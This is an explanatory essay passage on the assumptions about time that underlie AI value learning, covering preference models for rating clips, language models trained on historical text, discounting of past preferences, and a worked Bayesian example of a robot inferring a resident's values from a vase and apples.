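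## Stating and testing the time assumptions

An AI that ignored old churches and learned from the judgements of people alive now would still have to assume how far ahead those people were looking. The usual method makes this assumption implicitly.

### Judging short clips

In a common kind of value learning, people watch two short clips of a robot or a game character and pick the one they prefer. The learner then looks for a reward function that explains their choices, which requires a rule for how people score a clip. The usual rule is the partial return, the sum of the rewards collected during the clip. Under this rule, raters don't care what happens after the clip ends, so their planning horizon is the length of the clip.

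Suppose one clip shows Alice planting an apple tree, which has a reward of -3 because of the effort, and the other shows her asleep in a chair, which has a reward of 0. A rater who likes apples picks the first. The partial return can explain this choice only if planting itself has a higher reward than sleeping, so the learner wrongly infers that people enjoy the work of planting.

Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, add what the rater expects to happen next. They call the result the bootstrapped return:

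$$\text{score} = \sum_{t=0}^{n-1} r(s_t, a_t) + V(s_n)$$

The clip has $n$ steps, $r$ is the reward function, and $V(s_n)$ is the reward the rater expects from the clip's last state onwards. The learner estimates $r$ and $V$ together. If the clip ends with a newly planted tree, $V(s_n)$ is high because the rater expects fruit, so $r$ can still be negative for the digging.

This also helps when raters are wrong about the world. In an example from Marklund and Van Roy, a robot looks for treasure on a grid and loses 1 point per step. In one clip, it loses 1 point and ends at the left edge. In the other, it loses 2 points and gets closer to the treasure. A rater might still prefer the first clip because they mistakenly believe that a robot leaving the grid on the left reappears on the right.

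A third rule, the cumulative advantage, scores each action by how far it falls short of the best one available. A learner that uses this rule with a correct map sees that the rater favours a dead end and concludes that the rater likes the left edge. With the bootstrapped return, the mistake ends up in $V$, so the AI can discard $V$ and plan with $r$ and the correct map.

Marklund and Van Roy prove that, under certain conditions, a reward function learned this way ranks possible futures as the person does. Two of these conditions are assumptions about time: the person must not discount the future at all, and must believe that the effects of any clip eventually wear off. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to someone who expects whole vases to stay whole and broken ones to stay broken.

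Even so, the bootstrapped return seems the safer assumption. If raters ignore the future, the learner can set $V$ to zero everywhere and still find a good reward function. A learner that uses the partial return can't make a similar adjustment if raters look ahead.

Another approach keeps the learner's rule and changes how people judge. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tried this in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, using a delivery game in which a vehicle loses 1 point per move, gains 1 for each coin and gains 50 for reaching its destination. They tried to get some people to judge by the partial return and others by "regret", the cumulative advantage with its sign reversed.

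| What the researchers changed | People per group | Shift towards partial return | Shift towards regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed each clip's score | 39 to 43 | Yes | Yes |
| Taught people to calculate the score | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Taught them in one game, tested them in another | 10 | Yes | No |
| Reworded the question | 9 | Small | Not significant |

In the last experiment, the neutral question was "Which path do you prefer?" Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved people slightly towards the partial return.

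People whom nobody had tried to influence already tended to consider more than what happened in the clip. In the second game, regret fitted their choices better than partial return fitted the choices of people trained to use it. This gives some reason to doubt the usual rule, although the groups were small and everyone had learned the game's rewards beforehand. Training also didn't always help when people followed it. In the first game, people learned to judge by partial return, but the reward function learned from their choices got worse.

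Most chatbot training asks people to compare single answers, so the clip is only one step long and the choice of rule makes little difference. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues expect the choice to matter more when developers train language models on longer tasks. Raters can be trained to ignore the future, but the people who built old buildings can't, because they are dead.

### Learning values from dated text

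A language model picks up values from its training text, so the dates of that text are also a time assumption. In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) collected text from 1221 to 2022 and used it to adapt two sizes of Meta's Llama 3 model to each of nine centuries. They gave the models a long questionnaire about morality and worldview. The models' answers about worldview generally differed more the further apart their centuries were, but their answers about basic moral concerns looked similar across all nine.

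Qiu and colleagues suggest that some basic parts of morality have been fairly stable, but they acknowledge that their models reflect historical values only to a limited degree. All the models started as Llama 3, which had already learned from a lot of modern text, and this could also make them similar. The mix of sources also changes from century to century, so an apparent change in values could come from a change in the sources, such as from sermons to court records.

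Researchers can avoid the modern starting point by training a model only on old text. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained on text from before 1913 and a test of 2,344 events, built to check, among other things, that the model contained no information from later years. A larger model called Talkie was trained only on English text published before 1930.

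In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) had Talkie and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 complete 12 sentences about contested moral questions, such as whether a married woman should take a paid job if her husband can support the household. The two models took opposite sides on 10 of them.

That probably overstates the difference between the periods. The researchers deliberately picked contested topics, including some on which survey answers have changed a lot since the 1970s. GPT-5.5 also declined to take a side in 94 of 300 trial answers, so they made it choose. When they compared Talkie's answers with the oldest available Gallup polls, the two agreed on five of eight questions. Random guessing would do at least that well about 36% of the time, and the polls were all later than 1930. So the choice of period clearly affects the values a model learns, but it's much less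 clear that people at the time held those values.

Models trained on old text can also learn its prejudices. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes models trained on Polish text from before 1918. Given the phrase "The Jewish question in Galicia", the smaller of two models produced a hostile stereotype of a Jewish tavern-keeper. The larger one, given a neutral newspaper opening, wrote a birth notice. These are single samples, so they show that the models learned the prejudice but not how often it would appear in their output.

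The people who wrote things down were also not typical. For example, a mason who couldn't write may have left a bridge but no record of their views. *Chronologic* (2026) warns that the written record is a biased sample of past behaviour, and that training may flatten the differences that remain.

### Discounting what people used to want

An ordinary language model learns from whatever text is available, so each period counts roughly in proportion to how much of its text has survived and reached the training data. Konya, Turan and colleagues (2023), in *Deliberative Technology for Alignment*, propose choosing the weights explicitly. They want powerful systems to follow "the will of humanity", by which they mean everybody's considered preferences about the future. In an appendix, they multiply the weight of past preferences by a number $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, for each step back in time:

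$$\text{weight of a preference from } k \text{ years ago} = \alpha^k$$

With $\alpha = 0$, only present preferences count. With $\alpha = 0.9$ per year, preferences from 25 years ago get 7% of the weight of present ones, and those from a century ago get almost none. With $\alpha = 0.99$, preferences from a century ago still get 37%. If every year supplied the same amount of evidence, over a third of the total weight would go to preferences more than 100 years old, nearly all held by people now dead.

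Konya and colleagues leave open whether the dead should count, and for now include only people alive at the time. If the dead have a claim of their own, $\alpha$ sets how quickly that claim expires, which is an ethical choice. If old preferences matter only as evidence about living people, $\alpha$ should depend on how fast values change, which researchers can try to measure. A correlation of 0.8 between generations, as in the earlier calculation of how values fade, is equivalent to about 0.991 per year.

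A single $\alpha$ is too crude a rule for weighing evidence. Konya and colleagues themselves point out that the view that killing is bad lasts for generations, while demand for cargo trousers does not. Old evidence also loses its value once newer evidence provides the same information. If each generation learns only from the one before, and an AI already knows exactly what today's parents value, knowing the grandparents' values won't help it predict the children's. The grandparents' values should then get zero weight, but $\alpha = 0.99$ would give preferences from 50 years ago a weight of 61%.

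The proposal's main merit is that it puts the assumption in the open, where people can argue about it.

### What a method should declare

Anyone who infers values from things people have made should state at least six assumptions. The table uses the village's stone bridge as an example.

| Assumption | Example | Why it matters | A possible check |
|---|---|---|---|
| History length | Villagers have had the bridge for 150 years | A longer history suggests more strongly that they want it kept, and less strongly that they want a second one | Dated accounts |
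| Starting state | There was a ford and no bridge | If the bridge was there first, the villagers only left it standing | Old maps |
| Planning horizon and form of discounting | The builders always looked 20 years ahead and counted each year equally | A stone bridge implies that durability is worth over 20 a year at a 5-year horizon, but only over 2 at 50 years | Other choices whose benefits came at different times |
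| Whose actions count | The council decided, and the carters had no vote | The bridge may reveal nothing about what the carters wanted | Records of who could vote or refuse |
| How values may have changed | Values correlate at 0.8 between generations | Otherwise the AI will mistake the builders' values for those of living people | Surveys and recent choices |
| Cost of altering the thing | Removing the bridge would cost 400 and need four landowners' consent | People keep things they dislike if removing them costs too much | Times when removal was cheap |

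The assumption about how hard something is to change is easy to overlook because it can be part of another number. In the vase-and-apples model, an indifferent Alice breaks the vase with probability 0.05 at each step. The equivalent for a law is the chance per year that people who disliked it would repeal it. If that chance is 5%, an unpopular law has only a 0.6% chance of lasting a century, so a law's survival for that long is good evidence that people accept it. If a constitution makes repeal so hard that the yearly chance is 0.1%, an unpopular law has a 90% chance of lasting a century, and its survival is almost no evidence that people accept it.

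Yakura and colleagues list what researchers should report about models trained on old text: the sources, their cut-off date, whom the model is supposed to represent, and a test for leaks of later information. Researchers can't test for leaks by asking the model what year it is, or rule them out by telling it to stay in period.

Hiding the recent past from the learner would also help test its time assumption. A household robot could infer Alice's values from photographs taken in January, once with $T = 10$ and once with $T = 100$, and predict what her kitchen will look like in December. Qiu and colleagues include a similar task, in which a method is given the preferences of successive centuries and has to predict later ones. An assumption that leads to bad predictions is probably wrong, but a wrong assumption can also predict well, as it did when the learner inferred that Alice valued saplings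 for their own sake.

### Fixing, varying or averaging

Often nobody knows the right horizon. In the vase-and-apples model, for example, the robot might not know whether Alice moved in 10 steps ago or 100.

The robot could fix $T$, which is fine if a dated tenancy agreement supports the choice. Otherwise, it will be unjustifiably confident about whether Alice likes apples, because the $T$ it happens to pick will determine whether it infers that she is keen on them or indifferent.

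The robot could instead try many values of $T$ and report which conclusions change, which is called sensitivity analysis. An intact vase is evidence of caring at every history length, but the apples stop being evidence of keenness at about $T = 25$. The robot therefore no longer needs to know exactly when Alice moved in, only whether she has been there for more or less than 25 steps. The same approach works for planning horizons. For any horizon between 5 and 50 years, the bridge builders' choice of stone shows that they valued durability at more than 2 a year.

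These conclusions are stable only across the values tested. If the builders discounted hyperbolically and every test assumed a fixed horizon, the tests could agree and still be wrong. The misspecification theorems also show that testing discount factors close to the true one doesn't guarantee a nearly correct reward function.

The third option is to give each history length a probability and average over them. If $T = 10$ and $T = 100$ are equally likely, the vase gives

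$$\frac{P(\text{intact} \mid \text{cares})}{P(\text{intact} \mid \text{indifferent})} = \frac{\tfrac12(0.990) + \tfrac12(0.905)}{\tfrac12(0.599) + \tfrac12(0.006)} \approx 3.1$$

and the apples give

$$\frac{P(\text{two apples} \mid \text{keen})}{P(\text{two apples} \mid \text{indifferent})} = \frac{\tfrac12(0.302) + \tfrac12(0.00000006)}{\tfrac12(0.015) + \tfrac12(0.273)} \approx 1.05$$

The robot has to average the probabilities, not the ratios. For the vase, the ratios are 1.65 and 153, and using their average of 77 would make the robot far too confident. The robot can't rule out that Alice is indifferent and has only just moved in, in which case she probably wouldn't have broken the vase yet. Even if the longer history were a million steps instead of 100, averaging the probabilities would give a ratio of at most 3.3 to 1.

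The apple result of 1.05 to 1 looks as if the robot has learned nothing, but it has in fact ruled out a great deal. If keenness and indifference were equally likely beforehand, the probabilities are now:

| | Moved in 10 steps ago | Moved in 100 steps ago |
|---|---|---|
| Keen on apples | 51% | 1 in 9 million |
| Indifferent | 3% | 46% |

So Alice is almost certainly either keen and new, or indifferent and long settled. A robot that reported only the average would hide this. Averaging the two best estimates of her picking rate, one apple every 5 steps and one every 50, would be even worse, because the result, about one every 9 steps, fits neither explanation.

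The vase and the apples also share the same $T$, so evidence about one affects the other. If the robot uses both together, the odds become about 1.8 to 1 that Alice is keen on apples and 2.9 to 1 that she cares about the vase. If she then says something about apples, the odds for the vase change too, because her remark helps to date her arrival. If she says she loves apples, she has probably just moved in, and the odds that she cares about the vase fall to 1.65 to 1. If she says apples bore her, those odds rise to about 24 to 1.

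Averaging is the best of the three if somebody can defend the probabilities. Otherwise, sensitivity analysis is a more honest choice. It's worth doing before averaging anyway, because it shows whether the probabilities matter.

### Who chooses the probabilities

It is hard to be neutral about $T$. Each row of this table gives the results for a different set of probabilities:

| Assumption about $T$ | An intact vase favours | Two apples favour |
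|---|---|---|
| 10 (90%) or 100 (10%) | caring, by 1.8 to 1 | keenness, by 6.6 to 1 |
| 10 or 100, equally likely | caring, by 3.1 to 1 | keenness, by 1.05 to 1 |
| 10 (10%) or 100 (90%) | caring, by 14 to 1 | indifference, by 8.2 to 1 |
| Every length from 10 to 100 equally likely | caring, by 7.3 to 1 | indifference, by 4.8 to 1 |
| Every doubling from 10 to 100 equally likely | caring, by 4.0 to 1 | indifference, by 1.3 to 1 |

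The last two rows both seem impartial. The first of these makes a history of 11 steps as likely as one of 99, while the second makes a history of 10 to 20 steps as likely as one of 40 to 80. Neither is obviously right, and their results for the apples differ by a factor of more than three.

Tenancy records could supply reasonable probabilities for a household, but nothing comparable exists for the planning horizons of people who built bridges in 1400. Averaging still requires an assumption about time, though it replaces one hidden number with a list of probabilities that a historian could criticise.

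### The pull towards leaving things alone

The conclusion about the vase held at every history length, but the one about the apples didn't. This difference will be common, because a longer history strengthens the case that people want to keep what they have and weakens the case that they want more. An AI that acts only on conclusions that hold at every length will therefore protect nearly everything and improve very little.

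Leaving things alone seems a good rule when a change would be irreversible, but not when the present arrangement keeps doing harm. It is fairly harmless with vases, but keeping the old licensing law costs the public 20 a year. It's worse still if the law survives because the people it hurts have given up opposing it.

Shah and colleagues suggest a partial remedy. The robot could split what it infers about Alice into the task she was doing and the conditions she maintained while doing it, such as not breaking vases. It would maintain those conditions but take its task from her instructions. This lets the robot change things when asked, but it will still treat every condition Alice never got round to changing as one she wanted.

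Qiu and colleagues have the same worry on a larger scale. They argue that an AI that only follows people's current values tends to reinforce them, including those later generations will regret. They therefore tested methods that extend past trends into the future. The simplest extends the most recent change in a straight line. If people rejected a statement in one century ($-1$) and accepted it in the next ($+1$), the method predicts $+3$, and the AI trains on that prediction as if people accepted the statement three times as strongly.

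This straight-line method never gave the best result. Following current values did best in some tests, and a more elaborate extrapolation did best in others. Qiu and colleagues call the results exploratory. They also note that new moral ideas, which seem to drive much of moral progress, don't appear in a trend until somebody has had them. An AI that acts on predicted values would in any case be overruling living people based on a forecast, which seems a serious drawback to accept just to avoid a bias towards the status quo.

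### Asking

The robot should usually ask Alice whether she wants more apples. Suppose picking apples gains 1 point if she wants them and loses 1 if she doesn't. If the odds that she wants them are 1.05 to 1, picking without asking gains about 0.02 points on average. Asking first and picking only if she says yes gains about 0.51, minus a penalty for interrupting her. Asking when she moved in would help nearly as much, and the robot would also learn something about the vase.

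However, nobody can ask about everything. Konya and colleagues calculate that if everyone on Earth contributed one statement about the future, rating them all at ten seconds each would take each person more than 30 lifetimes, even if they did nothing else. Answers also depend on how the question is worded, as the delivery game showed, and people may not know why they keep an old custom. When a bridge's builders are dead, an AI can infer what they were thinking only from the bridge and the records.

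Part of the original problem was that Alice forgot to mention the vase and the robot didn't know to ask about it. Shah and colleagues raise the possibility that a robot should tell Alice where her instructions conflict with the preferences it has inferred, and then ask her about the conflict. This is probably the best use for an uncertain horizon, because the robot can be quite unsure how long the vase has stood there and still have enough reason to stop and ask.
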